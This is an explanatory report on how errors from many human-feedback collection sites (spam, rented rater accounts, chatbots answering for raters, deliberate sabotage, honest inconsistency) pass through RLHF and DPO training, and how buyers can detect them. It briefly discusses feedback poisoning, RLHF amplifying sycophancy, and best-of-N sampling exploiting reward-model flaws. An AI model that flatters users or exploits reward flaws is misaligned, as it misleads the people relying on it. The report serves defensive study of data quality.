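# Do errors in distributed human feedback amplify when models are trained on it?

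## How feedback from many sites becomes a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of the models' responses. A model that has only learned to predict text writes fluently but often answers badly. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. In RLHF, people choose between pairs of responses, a second model learns from their choices to score responses, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly.

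According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. Companies spread this work across vendors, offices, platforms and countries. In this report, a site is any such unit that collects feedback under one management, and a rater is anyone who gives that feedback, whether for pay or as an ordinary user. A careless, biased or dishonest site adds errors to the pooled data. The effect of those errors on the finished model depends on the steps in between.

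### From prompt to comparison

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant trained on human feedback. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, which the team used to fine-tune the language model GPT-3, and then ranked alternative responses to prompts from a set of 33,000. The team fitted a reward model to these rankings to give each response a score. Finally, they trained the language model against these scores on 31,000 prompts without human labels, so any fault in the reward model affected training well beyond the responses that people had judged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, still presents these stages as the standard framework.

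A company that buys feedback first agrees on instructions with a vendor, often in a long document full of corner cases. It then sends out prompts with pairs of responses, preferably from a recent version of the model it is training, because models differ in how they write. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weekly batches, with more data wasted in the early batches than in the later ones. Other companies show two responses to their own users and record which one the user picks.

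Raters often judge two responses to a prompt on a graded scale, from "A much better" to "B much better". Before training, the team usually reduces each answer to a comparison, which records only which response was better. This discards the rater's own sign of doubt, because a slight preference for A gets the same label as a strong one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 of their own comparisons three days later, without seeing their first answers, and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. Their slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on the strong ones.

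### Pooling the comparisons and fitting a reward model

The team merges the comparisons from all sites and may multiply those from some annotator groups by a group weight, which makes them count for more or less in training. An annotator group is a set of raters who share a trait that affects their judgements, such as language, age or expertise, and it may span several sites. If all weights are equal, a site's influence on the pool is its share of the comparisons.

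Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, the rule that the log-odds of preferring one response over another equal the difference of their scores. For responses A and B with scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.85 and B scores 1.00, the difference is 0.85. Since e^(−0.85) is about 0.43, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.43), or about 70%. Adding ten points to both scores would not change this probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

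Training uses the rule to infer the scores from the recorded choices, adjusting the scores until those choices are as probable as possible. A comparison that contradicts the current scores changes them more than one they already predict.

Fitting one reward model to pooled feedback treats raters as interchangeable. If 70 raters choose A and 30 choose B, the 30 are treated as noise around a shared opinion, whether they were careless or wanted something else. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares this procedure to voting. It shows that, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to assign any score, the fitted scores rank responses by how often a randomly drawn rater prefers each one to a randomly drawn alternative. In voting theory, this is the Borda rule. A faulty site therefore acts like a block of votes, and its effect on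 the ranking depends on how close the responses' scores would be without it.

### Optimising the base model

The base model is the model before anyone optimises it on human feedback, usually after it has been through fine-tuning on written examples. Optimisation raises its scores but penalises it for moving away from its starting point. The usual objective is to maximise

expected reward − KL(trained model ‖ base model) / β

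The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from the base model's. Each response from the trained model is some number of times more likely under that model than under the base model, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that number. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the trained model often gives responses that the base model almost never gave. The penalty on this divergence matters because reward models are least reliable on responses unlike those that raters judged.

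The parameter β (beta) is the optimisation pressure: how strongly training favours high-scoring responses over staying close to the base model. Larger β means more pressure. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution of the objective, in which each response's probability is its base probability times e^(β × score), rescaled so that all probabilities sum to one. With only two possible responses, this becomes

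odds of B over A after training = odds before training × e^(β(r(B) − r(A)))

Because β multiplies the score difference inside an exponent, Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow during optimisation. The solution is an ideal that practical algorithms only approximate.

Best-of-N applies the reward model without further training. The system draws N responses from the model, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. A larger N means more optimization pressure. Only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the gaps between them. The method is simple to add to a finished model, and more draws improve the chance of a good answer if the reward model is sound. Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward model is flawed, more draws also make it easier to hit on a response that exploits the flaw.

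Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. In the exact solution above, a response's score determines how much likelier training makes it, so we can write the score in terms of the response's probabilities under the trained and base models. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives an objective for training the language model directly. Each comparison raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the base model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, but faulty comparisons now affect the language model directly, with no separately fitted scores to inspect first. DPO's beta is the inverse of the β used above, so raising it keeps the model closer to its starting point.

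### Errors, and disagreement that is not error

A judgement is wrong if the rater would have chosen the other response after reading and checking carefully under the buyer's instructions. Random error favours no kind of response. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) attributes it to passing human states such as inattention and fatigue. Some of it comes from what *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls non-attitudes, where raters have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. Over many judgements, random errors pull the rate at which a response is chosen towards 50%. They can shrink a response's lead but can't reverse it, except by chance in a small sample.

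Systematic error repeatedly favours one kind of response, and can come from an ambiguous instruction or a rater's lasting habits. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater choosing between correcting a user and agreeing with them might favour agreement because it feels more supportive, or because the rater holds the same false belief. Collecting more comparisons from the same people does not remove the error, because the new comparisons have the same bias.

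Fraud is feedback that is not the honest work of the person credited with it, and poisoning is feedback that someone plants to change the trained model. Both terms describe where feedback came from, while "random" and "systematic" describe the pattern of error it leaves. A script that clicks blindly on a rater's behalf produces random error. If a chatbot answers in the rater's place, the error is systematic, because the chatbot has stable leanings. Poisoning usually produces systematic error too, since the attacker wants one particular change. The fit of the reward model depends only on the pattern, but site managers also need to know the origin so that they can retrain a tired rater or shut out an attacker.

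These all differ from real disagreement, in which two careful and honest raters choose differently because they want different things. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses the word "noise" only for variation that comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines, and treats differences of belief and experience as signal. *NUTMEG* (2025) criticises older quality checks for treating every disagreement as incompetence, and newer methods that preserve disagreement for also preserving mistakes and sabotage.

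Anonymous A-or-B labels cannot show why raters disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this for a single question put to many raters. The same even split can arise when every rater picks at random, when half firmly want A and half B, or when all find the two responses equal and pick one because the form requires it.

Asking the same rater twice helps separate random choices from lasting disagreement. If everyone chooses between two answers at random, raters contradict their own earlier answers half the time, as often as two different raters contradict each other. If raters are evenly split but each has a stable preference, they never contradict themselves, while two different raters still differ half the time. The gap between the two rates measures the lasting part of the disagreement, and collectors can identify forced choices by adding a "no preference"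 button. The proof assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, so a collector should leave enough time for raters to forget their first answer. Repeated questions separate random error from stable differences, but they can't distinguish systematic error from real disagreement, because a rater with a fixed bias is just as consistent as one with a considered opinion. That distinction requires outside evidence, such as a fact that someone can check.

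### What "amplify" measures

Whether errors amplify depends on what is compared. This problem arose earlier in research on image classifiers. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) criticises an established measure for mixing different kinds of amplification and ignoring how common each attribute was to begin with. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) subtracts the bias in the labels from the bias in the predictions, so a result of zero means that the classifier is as biased as the labels, not that it is unbiased.

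For human feedback, a more convenient measure is a ratio called gain, which is the change in how often the model shows a behaviour divided by the change in how often the labels favour it. Errors amplify when the gain exceeds 1. Both changes are differences between two training runs, one on the pool with the faulty comparisons and one on the same pool with careful comparisons in their place. For example, if the faults raise the share of labels that favour flattery by 2 percentage points, the gain is 2.5 if the trained model flatters 5 points more often and 0.5 if it flatters 1 point more often.

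Shapira and colleagues instead define amplification as the trained model showing a behaviour more often than the base model did. By this measure, there can be no amplification even when the gain is well above 1. This can happen, for example, when training makes flattery rarer than it was in the base model, but careful comparisons would have made it rarer still.

Whether an error appears to grow depends just as much on the step from which it is measured. When one site in ten goes wrong, pooling cuts the shift in its labels to a tenth, and strong optimisation may then multiply what is left. The error in the finished model may therefore be smaller than in the site's own labels but larger than in the pooled labels. Gain as defined here starts from the pooled labels, so dilution by the other sites does not count as a success of the training method.

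### Ten sites, one of them faulty

This example uses invented numbers to follow an error through each step. A user claims, falsely, that antibiotics cure colds. Response A corrects the claim and response B agrees with it.

| Quantity | Value in the illustration |
|---|---|
| Sites | Ten, each with 10% of the comparisons and equal weight |
| Careful raters who prefer A, clear case | 70% |
| Careful raters who prefer A, near-tie | 52% |
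| Faulty sites | One of the ten |
| What the faulty site does | Either clicks at random or always picks B |
| How often the base model gives B | 20% |

Two responses might be nearly tied because the correction is clumsy, or because the belief hardly matters to the user's question. Raters at the site that always chooses B could be lazy, misinstructed or hostile, and the labels would be the same in each case.

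Even the clear case is fairly hard. Two raters who each prefer A 70% of the time agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters who compared summaries agreed 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. A manager whose raters agree more than 58% of the time should use a figure higher than 70%.

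The illustration also assumes that the model can give only A or B and that every site judges the same mix of prompts. Real sites often specialise. A site that supplies 10% of all comparisons may supply nearly all of those in its own language, in which case the other nine sites do little to dilute its errors in that language.

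## What goes wrong at collection sites, and how often

The faulty site in the example above either clicked at random or always picked B. Real sites fail in more ways, and outsiders rarely learn how often. Most public knowledge of fraud comes from journalists who obtained internal documents or spoke to anonymous contractors. Researchers have measured honest inconsistency in public datasets, where the same person sometimes judges nearly the same thing twice. The best-measured rates come from online surveys, which also pay strangers small sums to answer questions.

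### Spam in an expert programme

Scale AI, a data-labelling company in which Meta bought a 49% stake, ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" that was meant to give Google's AI systems training data from specialists. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what internal documents call spam: gibberish, false information and reasoning generated by GPT. The magazine *Inc.* obtained the documents, and Landymore summarises them in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

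The work often called for advanced degrees, but a former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told *Inc.* that nobody checked whether people had them. The manager also recalled that the team assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into a single group, where they spammed every task. Some contributors whom the company caught came back through a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from.

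If 800 spammers can end up in one queue, a programme's average spam rate is a poor predictor of the rate in any one batch. A buyer who samples a few hundred items from the whole programme could easily miss a batch that is almost entirely worthless.

Much of this spam was written work, where a reviewer can recognise gibberish. A random click in a comparison is harder to spot because it looks like any other label.

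Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, Scale told staff to reject or remove contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. These bans remove honest raters along with dishonest ones and change whose preferences the pool represents, and anyone with a VPN can get around them. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, drawing on June 2025 reporting by Business Insider, says Scale's spreadsheets also labelled some individual contractors as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned".

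Scale told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam "before anything goes to customers". The documents Landymore describes concern work submitted to Scale, so they don't show how much of it reached Google.

### Rented accounts

Scale also owns Outlier, a platform that pays raters according to the country they live in. An account registered in Spain or Canada therefore earns more than one registered in Kenya or India, and this difference has created a black market. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how two reporters went undercover to investigate it.

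A broker finds someone in a high-wage country who will lend their name, phone number and identity documents. The broker then opens an account through a residential proxy, which makes the connection appear to come from a home in that country. The resident passes the identity checks, a worker elsewhere does the tasks, and the two split the pay. One reporter posed as a Spanish resident and began this process with a broker, but stopped when Outlier required photo identification.

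When the reporters tried to buy an account, one seller took $100 and then demanded another $50 without handing it over. When they posed as an account owner offering 40% of the earnings, six people in Kenya responded. One said that the owner of a Canadian account was already giving him 50%. Another said that he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

These claims come from sellers, some of whom are plainly swindlers. The WhatsApp group the reporters joined had about 1,000 members, but we can't infer from that how many Outlier accounts are rented.

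Outlier's spokesperson said every contributor must pass identity verification before working, and that the company monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts. The company did not directly answer whether it could be certain that the person who signed up was the one doing the work.

Using a rented account counts as fraud in this report, but the judgements made through it may be careful and correct. One of the workers in Kenya advertised his skills in maths and chemistry, and may have been better qualified than the Canadian whose account he used. The damage to the records is more certain. A buyer who wants to know what Spanish raters prefer, or who gives their comparisons extra weight, will count a worker in Nairobi as Spanish if he rents a Spanish account.

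Rented accounts also undermine checks that rely on agreement between raters. If one person runs 40 accounts, a buyer may mistake one opinion, or one set of instructions, for independent agreement among 40 raters.

### Chatbots in the rater's place

In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* on contractors who had used AI to do rating work for OpenAI. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that the projects can involve more than ten thousand people. Some of these contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, including for sycophancy.

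Two of the three said companies had removed people for using AI. One said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another contractor admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

The documents forbid reviewers to use AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and unusually fast work. The first two signs appear only in writing. A rater who asks a chatbot which response is better and clicks on its choice leaves no prose to inspect, so reviewers may mostly catch people who do written tasks.

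Mercor, which hired two of the contractors, said that its contracts prohibit using language models for this work and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in Cox's report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

A chatbot can introduce the same systematic error at many sites. If raters at ten vendors all consult the same popular chatbot, the data from all ten will have the same bias, and a buyer won't detect it by comparing vendors.

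Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies and said they sometimes sabotaged the work by choosing at random or picking the worst output. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

In the clear case from the earlier example, careful raters choose A 70% of the time. A rater who ignores the task chooses it 50% of the time, and one who always picks the response they think is worse chooses it 30% of the time. Sabotage therefore lowers the rate by 40 percentage points per rater, twice as much as random clicking.

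| Share of raters who choose A | Clear case | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| All raters careful | 70% | 52% |
| 5% choose at random | 69% | 51.9% |
| 5% choose the worse response | 68% | 51.8% |

So the contractor was roughly right about the pooled labels, as long as few raters behave this way and those who do are not concentrated in one language or subject.

None of these reports measured an effect on a model. They also don't give a rate of fraud, because they have no reliable count of how many raters cheated or how many tasks they did. The number of people a company removes is a poor substitute, since it rises when more people cheat but also when the company looks harder for cheating.

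### Honest raters who contradict themselves

Raters who try to do the job properly also give unreliable answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had scored nearly the same thing twice. PRISM participants talked to language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

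To find similar prompts, the researchers used a model that converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. In PRISM, they kept pairs of prompts that had a similarity of at least 0.9 and were scored by the same person. In PluriHarms, where nobody scored an identical prompt twice, they lowered the threshold to 0.7. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

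| Dataset | Pairs of scores | Inconsistent | Typical rater's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

Both percentages should be read with caution. For PRISM, a robustness check in the same paper applies the same similarity threshold to a far larger pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. That is close to the typical rater's rate and nearly three times the headline 19.9%, so anyone quoting that figure should say which pool it comes from.

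The PluriHarms figure rests on only seven pairs of prompts. In three pairs, the prompts were the same request in different words. In the other four, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. For example, one prompt was about how a school records students' grades, while its partner was about students' personal details more broadly. A careful rater might well score these 15 points apart.

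The detailed results suggest this happened often. On the four unequal pairs, about 106 of the 392 pairs of scores (27%) differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected. These appear to make up over two-fifths of the 240 supposed inconsistencies.

The three equivalent pairs give a fairer measure. The two scores for a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request reworded.

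The researchers also examined 44 inconsistencies in PRISM where the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical, and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference to report. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. However, PRISM often shows participants several replies side by side, so the same reply may score lower when the others are better.

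### Why inconsistency can change the majority's answer

Ghafouri and colleagues also found a pattern in these contradictions that more data would not remove. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. The more consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

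For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. A safety team that filters raters only to make its labels more consistent may therefore also make them noticeably stricter.

The 13.2-point gap is between the two halves of the pool. If both halves supplied equally many scores, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, which is still enough to change the verdict on prompts near the middle of the scale.

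It is also unclear which half is right. Someone who scores every prompt about self-harm close to 100 will look very consistent, because the scores have little room to vary. The scores will vary more and average lower if the rater distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones. Part of the correlation could therefore come from how people use the scale rather than from carelessness. Before removing the inconsistent raters, a buyer should have experts judge a sample of the prompts whose verdict would change.

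Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of their inconsistency. This makes inconsistent raters hard to screen out at recruitment. It also gives some reason to expect honest inconsistency at every site, although the study did not compare sites. The researchers leave open whether filtering out these raters would produce a better reward model.

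### What published noise rates measure

Papers on training with faulty labels often begin with an estimate of how many labels in well-known datasets are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for five such datasets.

| Dataset | Who judged the responses | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
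| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

The researchers ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for suspicious labels, and divided the number it flagged by the size of the dataset. Nobody rechecked these labels by hand. Programs of this kind train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the remaining labels, and flag a label when the model predicts a different one with high confidence. The "noise rate" is therefore how often labels conflict with a model's predictions.

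The result for SHP shows why this is a poor measure of error. If 47.77% of two-way labels were wrong, they would be barely more accurate than coin flips. More likely, the model often couldn't predict what people preferred.

The form of the labels may explain part of the gap between datasets. Pan and colleagues use reward models that score each response on its own. This suits HelpSteer, where people rated individual responses, but HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred. If a good response loses to an excellent one, a model given only the losing response may reasonably predict that people liked it, and the program would then flag an accurate label.

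Counting every vote against the majority as a mistake has the same weakness. Even if every rater were careful, this method would give an error rate of 30% in the clear case above and 48% in the near-tie.

The measure can also miss errors completely. If nearly all raters reward flattery, a model trained on their labels will learn to predict that raters prefer flattery, and the program will flag the few who preferred an honest correction. The dataset will have a low noise rate despite a serious systematic error.

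These estimates are still useful for deciding which comparisons to recheck first. To estimate actual error, a buyer has to draw a random sample of labels and have people judge them again under the same instructions, with enough time and expertise to get them right. Rechecking only the flagged labels would miss errors that the model shares with the raters.

### What online surveys reveal about paid answers

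Opt-in surveys recruit people who volunteer through websites and apps, usually for a small reward. Survey researchers can compare these surveys with panels recruited from randomly chosen home addresses, a benchmark that buyers of human feedback rarely have.

Pew Research Center found in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) that 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources were bogus, depending on the source, compared with 1% in panels recruited by address. Pew identified bogus respondents by signs such as written answers unrelated to the question.

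The bogus respondents tended to choose positive options, such as approving of whatever the question was about, rather than answer at random. This pushed the results in one direction. A rater with the same habit would give high scores to everything. The habit would do little harm where raters choose between two responses, but could distort a project that asks them to approve or reject responses one at a time.

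Bogus answers are also more common among people who claim to belong to certain groups. In 2024, Pew warned that opt-in polls are especially misleading about young and Hispanic adults. In one of its tests, 12% of opt-in respondents who said they were under 30 also claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Some of them had probably misreported their age too. People who take surveys for money have a reason to claim whatever identity will qualify them, and raters have the same reason to claim that they know a rare language or have a degree.

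Bogus raters concentrated in this way can make up a large share of one group even when they are rare in the whole pool. Suppose a pool has 10,000 raters, of whom 1,000 claim to speak a language that pays extra. If 500 raters (5% of the pool) are bogus and half of them claim this language, bogus raters make up 25% of that group and under 3% of everyone else.

| Share choosing A among raters who claim the language | Clear case | Near-tie |
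|---|---|---|
| No bogus raters | 70% | 52% |
| 25% bogus, choosing at random | 65% | 51.5% |
| 25% bogus, always choosing B | 52.5% | 39% |

If the bogus raters always choose B, the group's majority reverses in the near-tie and almost disappears in the clear case. A manager who sees only the pool's overall 5% rate would expect neither result. Giving the group extra weight would make the problem worse.

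Pew's figures date from before capable chatbots were widely available. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that uses a language model to answer surveys as if it were a person. The program passed 99.8% of its attention checks, which are questions designed to catch people who aren't reading, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. The experiment doesn't measure how many respondents already use such a program, but it means that buyers of feedback no longer have good evidence that a person is doing the work when attention checks are passed.

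### The failures compared

The last column of this table matters most to a buyer who plans to compare sites, because an error that affects every site equally will not show up in that comparison, however large it is.

| Failure | Evidence | Direction of error | Does it cluster by site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Internal documents and former contractors, in Landymore's account; no rate | None for gibberish or random clicks; systematic for chatbot text | Yes, in the one case described |
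| Rented accounts | Undercover contacts by AlgorithmWatch; no rate | Often none, but the work counts towards the wrong group | Probably, around platforms and brokers |
| Chatbots replacing raters | Documents and anonymous contractors, in Cox; no rate | Towards the chatbot's own leanings | Unknown; may be the same everywhere |
| Deliberately bad choices | One anonymous contractor, in Cox | Towards worse responses | Unknown; this person worked for several companies |
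| Honest inconsistency | Ghafouri and colleagues; 29.2% of score pairs on equivalent PluriHarms prompts differed by over 15 points | Associated with more lenient harm scores | Not tested; raters' traits barely predict it |
| Bogus survey respondents | Pew; 4–7% in opt-in sources, 1% in address-based panels | Towards positive answers | Yes, by recruitment source and claimed identity |

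## Finding faulty raters and sites before training

A buyer can check raters before training a reward model on their comparisons. This table lists the checks roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Each check misses some of the failures described above, so a buyer needs several.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and duplicates | One person or script behind many accounts | Rented accounts whose owner passes the identity check |
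| Timing and process records | Work too fast or too regular to be honest | Slow cheats, and raters who click on a chatbot's choice |
| Questions with known answers | Blind clicking | Occasional carelessness, and errors on hard comparisons |
| Repeated comparisons | Random choices | Any fixed habit, including a chatbot's |
| Comparisons shared by all sites | A site that differs from the rest | Errors common to every site |
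| Expert re-rating of a random sample | Errors common to every site | Errors that the experts share |

### Accounts and timing

Identity checks compare documents, payment details and connection records across accounts. Rented accounts pass these checks, but comparing answers can still expose a person or script that runs several accounts, because the answers from those accounts will match too often.

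This only works on hard comparisons. In the clear case from the earlier example, two careful raters agree 58% of the time, so two who judge independently would give identical answers to 50 such comparisons less than once in 600 billion tries. A pool of 10,000 raters contains only about 50 million pairs, so a perfect match is strong evidence of copying. If the questions are so easy that 95% of raters choose the same answer, about one honest pair in 150 would match on all 50, and the buyer would wrongly accuse about 340,000 pairs.

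Organisers of multi-centre medical studies look for similar signs. *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia* describes a search for centres that enrolled many patients on one day, recorded the same pattern of visits for several patients, or had suspiciously few missing values. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, wrote programs that flag visits dated on holidays and measurements too close to the average. A rating platform could check for accounts that spend the same time on every comparison, or that work 20 hours a day, which suggests that several people share a login.

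Speed is the most obvious sign of a faulty rater. A rater who compares two 300-word responses in 20 seconds would have to read 1,800 words a minute to finish both. But an expert may spot a fatal mistake in the first line, so comparing each rater's time with other raters' times on the same pair is fairer than setting one limit for all. Timing won't catch someone who pastes both responses into a chatbot and waits for its answer.

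### Questions with known answers

A gold question is a comparison whose right answer the buyer already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for these questions. The answer must be nearly certain, because careful raters and raters who click without reading give almost the same answers when the two options are nearly tied. The question must also look like ordinary work, or raters will be careful only on the gold questions.

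They find such questions in bulk by scoring unlabelled comparisons with an existing reward model and keeping those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six human preference datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label over 90% of the time among the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. They suggest that experts then screen the candidates. This is important because a reward model that has learned to favour flattery would score flattering responses as right answers, and the buyer would fail the raters who preferred the correction.

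Liu, Cai and colleagues compared disguised gold questions with open instructions, such as "Please select the first option", on 90 raters from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. For each type of question, they compared how accurately raters who got every test question right and raters who missed any judged ordinary comparisons. The gap in accuracy was larger with the disguised questions, so these are better at separating accurate raters from inaccurate ones, but the result doesn't show that they make anyone work harder. A chatbot also passes nearly all of the open instructions, as described earlier.

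The researchers recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred. This illustration shows how well 20 questions work with a pass mark of 16.

| Rater | Right on each gold question | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 95% | 99.7% |
| Clicks blindly on a fifth of the work | 86% | 86% |
| Always clicks blindly | 50% | 0.6% |

A 20-question test is enough to catch a rater who never reads, but it passes most raters who do a fifth of their work without reading. Raising the pass mark to 19 would catch 79% of this second group but also fail 26% of careful raters.

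### Asking the same rater twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two ways of measuring carelessness. An expert can judge some of a rater's comparisons again, or the rater can judge some of them twice without being told. In their model, a rater judges a share η (eta) of comparisons carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. The expected rates of agreement are:

agreement with an expert = 1/2 + cη/2

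agreement with oneself = 1/2 + (1 − δ)η/2

c is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2), where p is the chance that a careful rater chooses response A and q is the chance that the expert does. c is small when most comparisons are near-ties or when the rater and the expert want different things. δ (delta) is the chance that even a careful rater answers at random the second time.

In the clear case, p and q are both 70%, so c is only 0.16. The table shows how many judgements are needed to tell a fully careful rater from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching the less careful one. It assumes the buyer already knows how often fully careful raters agree.

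| Compared with | Fully careful rater agrees | Rater careful 80% of the time agrees | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 58% | 56.4% | About 7,500 |
| Majority verdict of a large expert panel | 70% | 66% | About 1,050 |
| The same rater, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | About 64 |
| The same rater, δ = 0.64 | 68% | 64.4% | About 1,340 |

The last row uses the experiment described earlier, in which people repeated only 68% of their own choices after three days. If those people were all careful, repeated comparisons would lose most of their advantage. Liu, Wang and colleagues used a far more optimistic δ of 0.02 in their payment simulations. A buyer should measure δ on a few trusted raters before relying on this check.

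The researchers also used four preference datasets to estimate how many comparisons an expert would need to check per rater. On three of them, where many choices were close, the number was 100 to 500. This was a best case because it assumed an ideal test based on the true preference probabilities. The fourth dataset had clearer choices and needed far fewer. If a rater produces 1,000 comparisons a week, checking 100 to 500 of them every week would take so much expert time that the company might as well have the experts do the rating.

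The model assumes that careless raters choose at random, but a careless rater who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent. Swapping the order of the two responses when a comparison is repeated exposes a rater who always clicks on the left, but not one who always picks the longer response or asks the same chatbot.

The same paper examines how to pay raters when the company can't see how careful they are. A bonus scheme pays a fixed extra sum to anyone who passes a quality check, while linear pay rises with each checked answer that passes. Both schemes do worse than if the company could observe quality directly, because raters dislike risk and want to be compensated for the chance that an unlucky sample costs them money. With n checked answers, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus and 1/n under linear pay. Raising n from 100 to 400 therefore cuts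 the shortfall to about 44% of its former size under a bonus and to 25% under linear pay.

These results come from proofs and simulations, not from a trial that paid real raters both ways. They also depend on raters having no easier way to look careful than to be careful. If a company pays for consistency alone, raters can earn full pay by always choosing the longer response.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

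When several people judge each comparison, a buyer can estimate how reliable each of them is without knowing any right answers. The standard method is the Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to comparisons with three possible answers: A, B or a tie. The calculation is a loop:

1. Guess the true answer to each comparison, usually by majority vote.
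2. For each rater, work out how often they give each answer when the guessed truth is A, B or a tie.
3. Use these rates to recalculate how probable each possible truth is for every comparison.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and A and B are equally likely to be better. The first rater chooses A and the other two choose B. If A is better, the chance of these three choices is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore four times as likely as B to be better, so the reliable rater outweighs the other two.

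Huang and colleagues summarise each rater in one score, the average of their success rates when response A is better, when response B is better and when the two tie. A rater who always finds the better response but never declares a tie gets 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.67. So the average score of 0.646 on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters, doesn't mean that its raters were wrong a third of the time.

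Most raters who scored below 0.4 had judged very few comparisons, so a buyer who dismissed everyone below that line would mainly lose newcomers. The researchers had no rater identities for another dataset, HelpSteer2, so they grouped labels by their position in the record. The resulting scores don't describe individual people.

Using the reliability estimates in training improved the model. With DPO on MultiPref, the full method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model from 35.55% to 38.30%. Without the estimates, the method reached only 35.77%. This shows that the estimates can improve a model on a general benchmark, but not that they find errors most raters share.

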